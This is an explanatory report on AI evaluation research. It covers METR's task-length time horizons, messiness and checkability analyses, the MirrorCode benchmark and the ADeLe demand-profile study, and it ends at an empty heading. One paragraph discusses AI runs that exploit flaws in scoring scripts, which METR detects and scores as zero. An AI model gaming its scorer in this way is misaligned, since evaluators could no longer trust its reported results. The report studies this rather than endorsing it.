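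The choice of factors adds to the doubt, because METR picked complications it expected to trouble the models of the time. A change that makes a task harder for people may not make it harder for AI. For example, when METR gave the files in one task meaningless names, o1 did better on average.

### Progress on messier and cleaner tasks

METR split the tasks into a messier half and a cleaner half and tracked successive models' success rates on each. If models had improved only on the cleaner tasks, METR's rising time horizons would be a poor guide to future performance on real work. Models did worse on the messier tasks throughout, but their success rates rose at a similar pace in both halves. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and the first half of 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on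 the messier tasks had plateaued or was much slower.

The comparison covers little more than two years and few tasks. Dividing about 104 tasks by both length and messiness leaves an average of 26 in each of four groups, and the group of short, messy tasks is smaller because such tasks are rare. The comparison could easily miss a moderate difference in the pace of progress. In a January 2026 note on the paper's limitations, METR acknowledged that it had too little data for some analyses of subsets. Kwa and colleagues also say that their checks don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the full range of software engineering work.

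Equal gains in percentage points can also reflect different gains in ability. Going from 5% to 45% raises the log-odds of success by 2.7, while going from 40% to 80% raises them by only 1.8. If models started lower on the messier half of the tasks and gained the same number of points, their ability on that half grew faster by this measure. Whether the trends look similar therefore depends partly on the scale, but on either scale progress was not confined to tidy tasks.

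### Do different AI systems find the same tasks hard?

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether different systems tend to succeed on the same tasks. For each pair of systems, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of success rates. The average correlation was 0.71. Much of this agreement is due to length, because every system does better on short tasks. When they used excess success rates instead, the average fell to 0.38. The first version of the paper, which covered fewer models, had similar figures of 0.73 and 0.40.

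Since 0.38 is still well above zero, something besides length makes the same tasks unusually hard or easy for different systems. Messiness and similar training data are two candidates. Errors in the human times would have the same effect. If METR overestimated how long people need for a task, every system would appear to do surprisingly well on it. The way METR ran the models may also contribute. Filan noted in the interview that GPT-4 and later models are more alike in which tasks they succeed on than earlier models are. Rein didn't know why, but thought it might be because METR had to run the oldest models with different software.

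The excess success rate in this comparison is not quite the one in the messiness regression. Here METR also divided the difference by the predicted rate:

(observed success rate − predicted success rate) ÷ predicted success rate

Suppose a system's success rate is 10 points above the prediction on two tasks, one with a predicted rate of 10% and the other 80%. Dividing the difference by the prediction gives 1.0 for the first task and 0.125 for the second. The correlation of 0.38 therefore depends heavily on long tasks, where predicted success is low and a few lucky attempts can produce a very large value. It supports the idea that tasks differ in more than length, but it doesn't measure how much of the agreement between systems is due to messiness.

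### Which result should have been the headline?

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, Witkin argues that METR emphasized the wrong result. No model in METR's graph succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of tasks. METR chose the messiness factors to capture how its tasks differ from hard real-world work, so Witkin considers the messier half more realistic and sees a strong case for making it the main result. METR instead became known for a graph of rising time horizons based on all the tasks. The first version of METR's paper had a section on messiness in the body, but the revision moved the details to an appendix and kept a short summary in the main text.

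METR did not comment on Witkin's essay before it came out. The obvious reply is already in the paper: messiness lowered success but didn't noticeably slow its growth. In METR's January 2026 note, the author similarly considers the most important results to be how fast time horizons are growing and when that rate implies they will reach one month, not the exact horizon of any model. The note also lists messiness among the ways METR's tasks differ from real work.

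Witkin doesn't accept that the trend in time horizons is reliable if their levels are wrong. Some HCAST tasks have public solutions, which could have helped models on those tasks, and the human times may be more inflated for long tasks than for short ones. This uneven inflation would distort the measured growth of time horizons, but it would have little effect on the comparison between the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, which uses plain success rates. Public solutions could affect that comparison if they were more common in one half.

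The 30% success rate is also not adjusted for task length, and the messier half contains more long tasks, so some of the low success is due to length rather than messiness. Nor does the figure measure success on real work, because programs score these tasks too and even the messiest task has only half of the 16 complications. A headline based on the messier half would have been more sobering and probably somewhat closer to real work, but still too favourable to AI.

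The choice matters less for long-range forecasts than for decisions about using AI today. At the pace METR observed on short tasks, 40 points in a little over two years, AI would close a 23-point gap in about 15 months. That delay hardly changes a forecast for 2030. But for someone deciding whether to give an AI system a messy task now, the same gap can mean a 27% chance of success instead of 50%. Witkin's complaint is therefore strongest against readers who took the time horizon as a measure of what AI could already do at work, an interpretation METR warns against in its January note.

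### Newer models and the revised tasks

The regression describes AI systems that are now old. METR added newer models, including OpenAI's o3, when it revised the paper, but the slope and R² match the first version's to three decimal places, so METR probably didn't rerun the regression.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. METR also changed 53 tasks and measured 14 models again. The announcement has new time horizons and growth rates but no new analysis of messiness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new measurements, still relies on the original paper for the claim that AI does worse on messier tasks. The page describes METR's tasks as much "cleaner" than economically valuable work and adds that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as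 a whole instead of a program scoring it.

There is some evidence that the slope from the 2025 regression no longer fits. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares two Anthropic models on tasks that include a version of symbolic regression, one of the two kinds of task that had seemed so hard for their length a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on every attempt, but its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded on 83%. One task cannot show that messiness in general has become less of an obstacle, but it does show that a particular obstacle can disappear quickly. Rein's best guess in 2025 was that METR would keep using time horizons and adjust them with multipliers for other properties of a task. Multipliers based on the 2025 regression might be badly wrong for current models.

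## Do checkability and familiarity explain what task length does not?

Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The messiness score is a single total, so it cannot show which properties separate the tasks GPT-5 always completes from those it never does.

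The 2026 analysis of GPT-5.4's labels used task data and software from METR to test each of the roughly 25 labels separately on newer models. Several of the labels represent the popular explanations for uneven performance, including Greenblatt's. The analyst found little or no support for any of these explanations, but the data don't rule out fairly large effects.

### The gap between predicted and observed success

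The analysis used METR's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which numbered 157 and five in March 2026, so it covered at most about 162 tasks. It left out METR's shortest tasks, which recent models nearly always complete. The analyst adjusted the labels, prompt and statistical measures on a small subset of tasks, then preregistered the three labels that seemed most promising before analysing the full set. Preregistration stops a researcher from picking the three best results afterwards and presenting them as the original hypotheses.

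The outcome was a gap, averaged over two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6):

gap = success rate predicted from human time − observed success rate

This gap is the excess success rate with its sign reversed. Suppose the four models' curves predict success rates of 60%, 70%, 60% and 70% on a task, and the observed rates are 40%, 70%, 50% and 60%. The gaps are 20, 0, 10 and 10 points, so the average gap is 10 points and the excess success rate is −10 points. A positive gap means that the task is harder for AI than expected for its length. The analyst reversed the sign again when reporting how each label relates to the gap, so a positive value in those results means that tasks with the label are easier for AI than others of their length.

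Averaging over models reduces the effect of lucky and unlucky runs, but it largely hides differences between models on individual tasks. On one RE-Bench problem, Opus 4.5 failed every run METR recorded, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on every run. That makes the task very informative about what changed between the two models.

### Labels that combine several conditions

Several labels, including the one for Greenblatt's claim, combine simpler labels. Most of the other combined labels concern hill climbing, which means repeatedly making a small change and keeping it if the score improves.

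| Combined label | When a task qualifies |
|---|---|
| Checkable, no new ideas | The AI can freely check a good proxy for its score, and the task needs no novel ideas |
| Greenblatt's claim | The same, and the work is purely software engineering |
| Hill climbing | The AI can freely check a good proxy, the score can rise in small steps, and the AI is unlikely to have to abandon a partly working solution |
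| Hill climbing with known methods | The same, and the AI can solve the task by combining approaches it already knows |
| Hill climbing with known methods, or routine | The same, or the solution is a routine application of well-known methods |
| Checkable and reversible | The AI can reliably tell whether its solution passes, and no mistake is hard to undo |

The preregistered three included "checkable, no new ideas", which is Greenblatt's claim without the restriction to software engineering, and "hill climbing with known methods, or routine". The second reflects the idea that an AI needs feedback only when it does not already know how to do the task, so a routine data-conversion script would qualify even if the AI had no way to score it.

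### Three measures and a correction

For each label, the analyst calculated its correlation with the gap and the difference in average gap between tasks with and without it. The analyst also calculated sign discrimination, which is how well the label predicts whether a task is easier or harder than expected, excluding tasks with gaps close to zero.

Sign discrimination can disagree with the other measures. Suppose five tasks with a label have excess success rates of 10, 10, 10, 10 and −60 points, and five without it have −10, −10, −10, −10 and 20. Both averages are −4, so the mean difference and the correlation are zero. But the label correctly predicts the sign of the excess for eight of the ten tasks.

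The correlation and the mean difference are much more closely related. For a yes/no label,

correlation = mean difference × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ s

where p is the share of tasks with the label and s is the standard deviation of the gaps. If s is 25 points, a 15-point difference gives a correlation of 0.30 when half the tasks have the label, but only 0.13 when 5% do. A label that nearly every task has, or nearly none, is therefore hard to connect with success even if it matters a lot.

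The analyst estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the tasks, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measures each time. The spread of the results shows how much a measure might change with a different selection of tasks. The analyst used the middle 90% of the results as the interval and counted a label as significant only if the whole interval lay above zero. Only 5% of the results fall below the interval, which suits a test for an effect in one expected direction.

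Testing many labels makes false alarms likely. If 25 independent labels had no effect, there would still be a 72% chance that at least one passed a 5% test. The analyst therefore also used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 25 labels, each must pass at 0.2% instead of 5%, which makes the intervals about 1.75 times as wide. The correction is stricter than necessary here because many of the labels overlap.

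### The result

All three preregistered labels had small effects with wide intervals, and one effect was in the opposite direction to the one expected. The analyst had also chosen a wider set of labels in advance. Of these, "only known approaches" was the only one significant in the expected direction after the correction, and it barely passed, on just one of the three measures. Even without the correction, few labels were significant, and some of those had effects opposite to what the analyst expected.

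The label "only known approaches" concerns novelty and familiarity, not checkability. A task qualifies if the AI can solve it by combining approaches it already knows, at least roughly, how to implement. It doesn't qualify if it requires a new approach, "somewhat tricky implementation details", or a combination that is hard to find by trial and error. These conditions nearly describe a task that is hard for AI, so GPT-5.4 may have withheld the label partly because a task looked difficult. The correction also accounted for the number of labels but not the number of measures, so each label had three chances to pass. The result justifies testing this label again on other tasks, but it is weak evidence that known methods explain AI's success.

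The analysis could have missed real effects of moderate size. By a rough calculation that assumes 162 independent tasks and corrects for testing 25 labels, a true correlation would have to be about 0.3 to have an 80% chance of passing the significance test. With the standard deviation of 25 points assumed above, a correlation of 0.3 means a 15-point difference between tasks with and without a label that half of them have. A label that accounted for 5% of the variation in the gap would pass only about half the time. The tasks are also not independent, because METR's whole suite consists of about 80 families of similar tasks. With 80 independent observations, the required correlation rises to about 0.4.

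In 2025, METR found a stronger correlation than this, about −0.5, between messiness and excess success. A correlation that strong with one of the new labels would probably have been visible. But METR's messiness score is a sum of 16 complications, which can correlate more strongly than any one of them, and the −0.5 was for older models. Newer models have less room to differ from the prediction on shorter tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, succeeds on 94% of attempts at tasks that take people between 16 minutes and about an hour. Most of the informative failures come from longer tasks, of which METR has few.

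### Why the labels explained so little

The analyst still believes that AI is much better at some kinds of tasks than others, even within METR's suite, and suggests several reasons why the labels might not have shown this.

The most convincing explanation is that METR's tasks are too alike. METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can evaluate. Much real work isn't like this. METR's example is documentation, whose quality is hard to test automatically because it is free-form text. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on collecting realistic evaluation tasks, calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear or its success is hard to check. It argues that all existing evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks, and that long human software projects contain more of them. Comparisons within METR's suite are therefore mostly between tasks that are easy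 to check and tasks that are slightly harder to check.

Familiarity may vary little too. *How to game the METR plot* notes that most HCAST tasks of 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning engineering, and that AI companies can easily create training data for such work. GPT-5.4's label for closeness to the training data lists standard coding, machine-learning engineering, data analysis and debugging as examples, and much of the suite is work of these kinds. The label for novel ideas probably varies even less, since a task counts as needing them only if those ideas are neither on the internet nor in the materials provided. Few tasks that a hired professional can finish in a day would meet that condition. If hardly any do, "checkable, no new ideas" is almost the same label as "checkable", and the analysis can barely test whether new ideas matter.

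Imprecise labels could also hide a real pattern. The analyst found some definitions vague and thought scales might have worked better than yes/no labels. Random labelling errors weaken all correlations, especially those involving a combined label, because an error in any one of its parts can change the whole label.

The outcome is also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the true length of a task. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the value in the report's earlier worked example, a threefold error moves a predicted success rate from 50% to 72% or 28%. An error in the human time can therefore create a 22-point gap on a task that is ordinary for AI. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but many tasks have few successful attempts or only an expert's estimate. Errors unrelated to the labels only widen the intervals, but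 related errors could bias the results. For example, a contractor without specialist knowledge may take far longer than an expert on a task that requires it, which would make the AI look surprisingly good at specialist work.

The shape of the success curve is a less likely explanation. In METR's tests on task families left out of the fitting, the logistic curve predicted about as well as most alternatives. The analyst also divided each gap by the variation expected at that predicted success rate, which gives more weight to surprising failures on easy tasks, but this did not meaningfully change the results.

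Cheating could also hide a benefit of checkability. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find runs in which an AI exploited a flaw in the scoring, and those runs score zero even if the AI could have solved the task honestly. The analyst mentions cheating only as a source of noise, but it could lower scores on checkable tasks in particular, because an AI that can see a scoring script has more opportunity to exploit it. If checkable tasks had a real 10-point advantage and cheating turned 10% of the attempts on them from successes into zeros, the advantage would disappear.

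The last possibility is that several properties matter and are correlated in complicated ways. From reading records of AI attempts, the analyst had the impression that models do best when a task is close to their training data or suits hill climbing, and that both advantages are connected with the models' difficulty in finding new approaches. The analysis was not designed to separate these influences. It tested labels one at a time, so it measured each label's total association with the gap without estimating how much each label contributes independently.

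This could hide an effect as easily as exaggerate one. In the invented table of 200 tasks in the first section, checkability raised success by 10 points, both on tasks that needed a new idea (from 30% to 40%) and on tasks that did not (from 70% to 80%). If half of the checkable tasks needed a new idea, compared with a quarter of the others, success would be 60% in both groups, and a test of checkability alone would show no effect. METR's suite may partly fit this pattern, since RE-Bench problems reward the AI for improving a measurable result but can be difficult research engineering. Combined labels do not solve the problem, because tasks with and without a combined label can still differ in other ways.

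### What remains of Greenblatt's claim

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's suite as a whole. The 2026 analysis instead compares tasks within the suite. METR fits each model's curve to the suite's results, so a property that nearly all the tasks share affects the curve and hardly affects the gaps between the curve and the results. If every METR task became easier to check and AI did better on all of them, the measured time horizons would rise, but no task would stand out as unexpectedly easy.

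The analysis does count against a simple version of the claim, in which any task with the right labels gets the full advantage. A twentyfold advantage is 4.3 doublings, which at a slope of 0.6 would raise a 50% chance of success to 93%. Such a difference between METR tasks of the same length should be obvious, at least among those long enough for models to fail often. Greenblatt also says that the tasks AI still fails in METR's suite are not typical software engineering, and that this partly explains the difference between the two time horizons. If so, there should be a pattern within the suite, but the analyst did not find a clear one.

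But a yes/no label can group very different tasks together. Greenblatt's argument depends on the AI repeatedly testing and repairing its work, which Greenblatt notes is harder for distributed systems and software built around complex algorithms. A two-hour METR task may qualify for the label because the AI can write a few tests for it, yet offer much less opportunity for repeated improvement. Checkability may also help more on longer projects, because the AI has more mistakes to recover from. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, while Greenblatt based the estimate on projects that take months.

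### MirrorCode

*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) describes a benchmark of larger software projects that METR funded and developed with the research group Epoch AI. The AI has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit this way, and Epoch AI believes that the most complex programs would take a human engineer months.

METR suggested two possible reasons why AI does better on MirrorCode than on METR's own suite. One is checkability, since the tasks come with a precise specification that the AI can check its work against. The other is familiarity, since AI companies may already train on similar tasks. Either or both could be right, but METR offered them as speculation, not as the result of a test.

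Checkability is unusually high. According to Epoch AI, the AI can run the original program on any input and compare the output with its own version's. It also gets documentation, example tests and a tool that scores its work on those tests, which it can use any number of times. It cannot determine its exact final score, because on average 34% of the tests are hidden and a solution must pass every test. But it can create any number of further tests by running the original.

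The evidence on familiarity is mixed. The programs are mostly open source, so models have probably seen the code during training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that AI recreated several programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on some that showed signs of it. Memorised code does not seem to explain most of the results, although Epoch AI cannot rule out a contribution. The screen also cannot rule out METR's suggestion, because a developer could train a model to recreate many other programs without showing it the code of these ones.

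MirrorCode differs from METR's suite in other ways that could explain the better performance. An AI can pick one failing test, look up the correct behaviour in the original program and fix its own version, so it can divide a huge project into many small repairs. The 2026 analysis included labels for this, such as whether the longest subtask takes less than 5% of the total time. But METR deliberately avoids tasks that people could trivially split into independent pieces, so its suite is poorly suited to detecting the effect. Spending also differs. One run on a large MirrorCode task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, according to Epoch AI. And since the human times for the largest programs are estimates, some of AI's apparent advantage may exist only because those estimates are too high.

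The benchmark allows a more informative comparison because, for its public ranking, Epoch AI has models recreate each program in two programming languages. These are generally Go, which is widely used, and Ada, for which much less code exists. The original program, its documentation and its required behaviour stay the same. If models did much worse in Ada, checkability could not be the reason, and familiarity with the language would be the leading explanation.

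## How do demand profiles predict success, and which demands matter?

The 2026 analysis of METR's tasks included too few tasks to estimate a separate weight for each label. Zhou and colleagues had about 100 times as many questions, and their statistical models used all of GPT-4o's ratings together, so their study is better suited to estimating separate weights, at least for required knowledge, novelty and length. It can't estimate a weight for checkability because the ratings don't cover it.

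### The questions and the 19 measures

Zhou and colleagues named their collection the ADeLe battery, for "annotated demand levels". It contains 16,108 questions of 63 kinds from 20 benchmarks, mainly ones from papers at AI conferences in 2024. The questions include law-school admission questions, olympiad mathematics, chemistry problems, calculations from patients' records, and questions about dates and the order of events. They started with 21,996 questions and discarded about a quarter, mostly because the recorded answer looked wrong, the wording was unclear, or two AI graders disagreed on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly.

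The preprint and the *Nature* version cover the same 15 language models. Six are from OpenAI, five are Llama models from Meta, and four are small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The share of questions they answered correctly ranged from 10% for OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to 84% for its reasoning model o1.

Each question has 18 demand levels and one further measure, unguessability.

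| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and search; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Fields of knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; formal sciences; applied sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
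| Extraneous demands (2) | Atypicality; volume |
| Not a demand (1) | Unguessability |

Zhou and colleagues call atypicality and volume "extraneous" because they can make a question harder without requiring more of any ability or field of knowledge. Volume is the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need, so it is almost the same as human time in METR's formula. Ten simple additions have a higher volume than one, but they demand the same level of quantitative reasoning. Unguessability is a percentage, such as 75% for a multiple-choice question with four equally plausible options or 100% for an open question that nobody could guess.

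### From demand levels to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one demand by plotting its success rate at each level of that demand and fitting a falling logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should answer about half the questions at that level, most at level 3 and nearly all at level 2. The 18 abilities together form the model's ability profile. Unlike Rasch abilities, they come from one model's results alone, so adding a new model does not change the others' scores.

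Most questions make several demands at once, which complicates the curves. A model may fail a physics question because the algebra is hard, even if it knows the physics. Comparing questions that differ in only one demand would be ideal, but six levels on 18 scales allow about 100 trillion combinations, and questions with a single demand above zero are rare. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues count a question towards a demand's curve only if none of its other demands has a higher level.

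Zhou and colleagues illustrate the rule with three questions that all have level 2 for identifying relevant information. A question about population counts towards the curve for that demand because it has no demand above 2. A question about a man called Baron Todd is excluded because it has level 3 for attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality. A question about a 58-year-old man is also excluded because it has level 5 for applied science and level 4 for natural science.

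The rule keeps out questions that are hard mainly for some other reason, but it does not isolate the effect of a single demand. The Baron Todd question counts towards three curves at level 3, so if a model fails it, all three drop. Other demands also tend to rise along each curve. Questions at level 2 of the natural-science curve have no demand above 2, but those at level 5 can have other demands as high as 5, so some of the drop in success between those levels may have nothing to do with natural science. A steep curve is not evidence that a demand has a large independent weight, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on how demands are correlated in the battery.

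Ability scores above 5 call for particular caution because the battery has few questions at the top level, and the best models still answer many of them correctly. Zhou and colleagues make every curve eventually fall by adding an artificial point with 0% success at level 20 and giving it half the total weight in the fit. The highest scores therefore depend heavily on that assumption.

Demand profiles can explain results that look contradictory. Zhou and colleagues compare four benchmarks that supposedly all test reasoning. One of DeepSeek's small models scored 90.5% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH (olympiad problems), 13.3% on the harder half, and 59.1% on GPQA (graduate-level science). The model's reasoning abilities are between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical GSM8K questions have reasoning demands of 0 to 2, while the harder OlymMATH problems have demands of about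 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems but much more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences, which would explain why the model did slightly worse on it.

Across the 15 models, knowledge abilities depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models had an advantage in logic, quantities, identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. That last result comes from only about 300 questions, according to the preprint by Zhou and colleagues.

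### From a profile to a prediction

The preprint has an invented example with four abilities and one question. The last column below shows the result of applying the Rasch model's sigmoid to each difference between ability and demand.

| | Ability | Demand | Ability − demand | Sigmoid of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dimension | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Second dimension | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
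| Third dimension | 4 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Fourth dimension | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

Zhou and colleagues predict that the system will fail because its second ability is two levels too low, and they describe such explanations as causal. A numerical prediction requires a rule for combining the four percentages, and the result depends heavily on that rule. The ordinary average is 67%, which predicts success. The geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 52%. Only a rule that uses just the lowest percentage gives 12%, which agrees with the verbal explanation.

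On the real data, Zhou and colleagues tried the ordinary average, the geometric mean and a compromise between them, each with an extra term for guessing. The compromise predicted best, with an average AUC of 0.76. None of these is the rule in which the weakest dimension determines success, so the results do not show whether that rule would predict better.

The choice of rule also affects what a weight means. A weighted sum gives each demand a constant effect and lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. If the weakest dimension determines success, a demand has no effect until it becomes the main obstacle, then a large one. The same demand could then matter a lot for one model and hardly at all for another.

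The main predictions come from a separate statistical model that Zhou and colleagues call an assessor. It is a random forest, which fits many decision trees to random samples of the data and averages their predictions. Each language model has its own assessor, which receives only a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability, not the question's text or the model's ability profile. Zhou and colleagues fitted each assessor on nine tenths of the questions, used it to predict success on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every question had a prediction.

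Zhou and colleagues compared the assessor that uses demand profiles with two that use the question's text. One represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word, and gives the average of a question's embeddings to a random forest. The other is Llama 3.1 8B, a language model they fine-tuned to predict from a question whether another model would answer it correctly.

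| Assessor | Average AUC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Demand levels and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The averages give more weight to models that answered more questions correctly. To measure calibration, Zhou and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bands and compared the average predicted probability in each band with the actual success rate. An error of 0.01 means the predictions were off by about one percentage point on average.

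On familiar benchmarks, the demand ratings and the fine-tuned model distinguish successes from failures equally well, but predictions from the ratings are better calibrated and take much less computation. Once GPT-4o has rated the questions, fitting and testing an assessor takes about 4 seconds on a laptop, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict, with an AUC of 0.88, and older, weaker models were harder.

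The score for word embeddings should be read with caution, because an assessor can do well just by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. GPT-4o answered 27% of the chemistry benchmark's questions correctly and 99% of the date-arithmetic questions. Averaging the embeddings of a question's words loses most of its meaning but keeps its topic, which often reveals the benchmark. The demand ratings could also predict success partly by identifying the benchmark, but they must contain other useful information, because their AUC stays at about 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the embeddings do no better than guessing.

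Zhou and colleagues also rated the questions using Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts learning goals into six levels from knowledge to evaluation. These ratings had an average AUC of only 0.66. Adding GPT-4o's overall difficulty rating raised this to 0.77, still below the 0.84 for the full demand profile. The full profile's AUC was almost the same when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, and still 0.80 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

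### Which demands the assessors use most

To find out which measures an assessor depends on, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the values of one measure among the questions and recorded how much worse the predictions became. This is called permutation importance. The table shows the six highest scores for each family of models.

| Rank | OpenAI | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowing what one knows (0.107) | Unguessability (0.128) | Knowing what one knows (0.143) |
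| 2 | Unguessability (0.100) | Logical reasoning (0.111) | Unguessability (0.082) |
| 3 | Learning and abstraction (0.083) | Knowing what one knows (0.085) | Learning and abstraction (0.073) |
| 4 | Formal-science knowledge (0.077) | Learning and abstraction (0.084) | Natural-science knowledge (0.065) |
| 5 | Logical reasoning (0.067) | Formal-science knowledge (0.080) | Spatial and physical reasoning (0.061) |
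| 6 | Identifying relevant information (0.064) | Identifying relevant information (0.079) | Formal-science knowledge (0.060) |

"Knowing what one knows" ranks first in importance for two families and third for the other. This demand is hard to judge from a question's text, and GPT-4o may give high ratings to questions that people or models seem likely to get wrong. If so, part of the demand's importance comes from how difficult the questions seem overall.

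Unguessability also ranks near the top everywhere, but it mostly describes the format of a test. It helps predict scores on multiple-choice benchmarks but has little relevance to real work, which seldom provides a list of answers to choose from.

Novelty (atypicality) and length (volume), which are central to the dispute over uneven performance, rank much lower. Atypicality is eighth for OpenAI and Llama and tenth for DeepSeek. Volume is tenth for OpenAI and seventh for Llama, and is not in DeepSeek's top ten. This is consistent with METR's finding that human time is a strong predictor, because exam-style questions vary much less in length than METR's tasks, so volume accounts for less of the variation in success.

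The importance of knowledge depends on the models. Formal science is the only knowledge field among the top ten demands for the OpenAI and Llama models, while natural and applied science also make the top ten for DeepSeek's models. This fits the ability profiles, since DeepSeek's small models learned to reason from a much larger one but could not hold as much knowledge. Weights estimated on one group of models may therefore be wrong for another, and all 15 models are now old.

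Permutation importance can misrepresent how much each demand matters on its own when demands are correlated. Suppose two demands had identical ratings on every question and together determined whether a model succeeds. The trees might use each demand for about half of their decisions. Shuffling one demand's ratings would make predictions only somewhat worse, because the other would still provide the same information, so both would look less important than they are. Shuffling also creates combinations of ratings that hardly ever occur, such as an olympiad problem that requires no reasoning, and the assessor's predictions for these are unreliable.

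The scores also have no sign, so a high score does not mean that a demand makes questions harder. Spatial reasoning ranks fifth for DeepSeek's models, but when Zhou and colleagues looked only at questions where no other demand was higher, it was the only demand whose higher levels were not associated with lower success. An assessor might be using the spatial reasoning level to identify questions from certain benchmarks.

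### Removing and merging demands

A more direct test is to refit the assessor without some of the measures. Zhou and colleagues did this with several groups of measures and also replaced the random forest with a logistic regression. All the figures are averages for familiar benchmarks.

| Inputs and method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| All 19 measures, random forest | 0.839 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 |
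| 11 merged measures | 0.825 |
| The six most important measures | 0.811 |
| All 19 measures, logistic regression | 0.801 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 |

Atypicality, volume and unguessability help predict success, but nearly all the predictive information they provide is also available from the other 16 measures. On their own, these three achieve about 70% of the full set's improvement over guessing (0.242 out of 0.339), but removing them from the full set loses less than 4% of that improvement (0.012 out of 0.339).

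Zhou and colleagues interpret the 0.742 as a sign that benchmarks contain unwanted influences: questions that models have memorised, long questions that bundle many easy steps, and answer options that make guessing easier. That is possible, but atypicality and volume also correlate highly with many other demands, which suggests another explanation. If unusual and long questions also tend to require more reasoning, both measures would predict failure even if novelty and length did not themselves cause it.

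Unguessability is only weakly correlated with the other measures, so it is surprising that the assessor predicts success so well without it. Perhaps the remaining ratings reveal which benchmark a question comes from, and therefore the usual answer format. Zhou and colleagues removed the three measures together, so their comparison can't confirm or rule out this explanation. It also doesn't show how well the assessor would predict success if only atypicality were removed, which would be a more useful test for the dispute about novelty.

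The merged version combines related demands and keeps the highest level in each group. It reduces the five fields of knowledge to one number, so a question that needs graduate-level medicine gets the same knowledge rating as one that needs graduate-level mathematics. Merging lowered the AUC by only 0.014. Information about a question's field evidently adds little to an assessor's predictions, at least when the assessor also has ratings for reasoning and the other abilities. Some fields may still matter more than others, because differences between fields could cancel out in the average, or the other ratings could indicate the field.

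The six-measure version also suggests that the measures overlap, since the other 13 of the 19 measures together add less than 0.03 to the AUC. Some of those 13 may still matter a great deal for a few questions. AUC is an average over all pairs of successes and failures, so it hardly responds to demands that are zero for most questions, such as understanding other minds and spatial reasoning.

The logistic regression could have provided the independent weights, but Zhou and colleagues used it only to compare predictions and reported its AUC without its weights. Its AUC was moderately lower than the random forest's, with the largest gap for o1 (0.796 against 0.853). A regression with one fixed weight per demand therefore misses some of the pattern, which could happen if the steps on a scale were uneven or if a demand mattered more in combination with others. Even a full list of weights would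 describe the data only approximately.

The more strongly two demands are correlated, the harder it is to separate their weights. Zhou and colleagues found mostly low or moderate correlations. Only two exceeded 0.8, and both involved learning and abstraction, a demand that often rises with critical thinking and logical reasoning. In a linear regression with two features, a correlation of 0.8 makes the margin of error on each weight about 1.7 times as wide as it would be with no correlation. That would be tolerable with 16,108 separate questions.

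But pairwise correlations can understate the problem, because several demands together may predict another one almost perfectly. The questions are also not independent, since they come from 20 benchmarks in nine papers, and questions from the same benchmark share a topic, a format and often a level of difficulty. None of the benchmarks varies widely in the demands it is meant to test while keeping the others low. For example, the questions in a benchmark of medical calculations differ mainly in how much attention a solver must pay to the patient's record.

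More results on the same questions are unlikely to help much. Zhou and colleagues combined the outcomes of all 15 models in a single assessor, with 15 times as much data and an extra input identifying the model, but its AUC was 0.838. Separating the demands would take new questions that combine them in unusual ways. The existing ratings and model results are public, so other researchers can estimate the missing regression weights and check how much they change when a benchmark is left out.

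### Criticism and later uses

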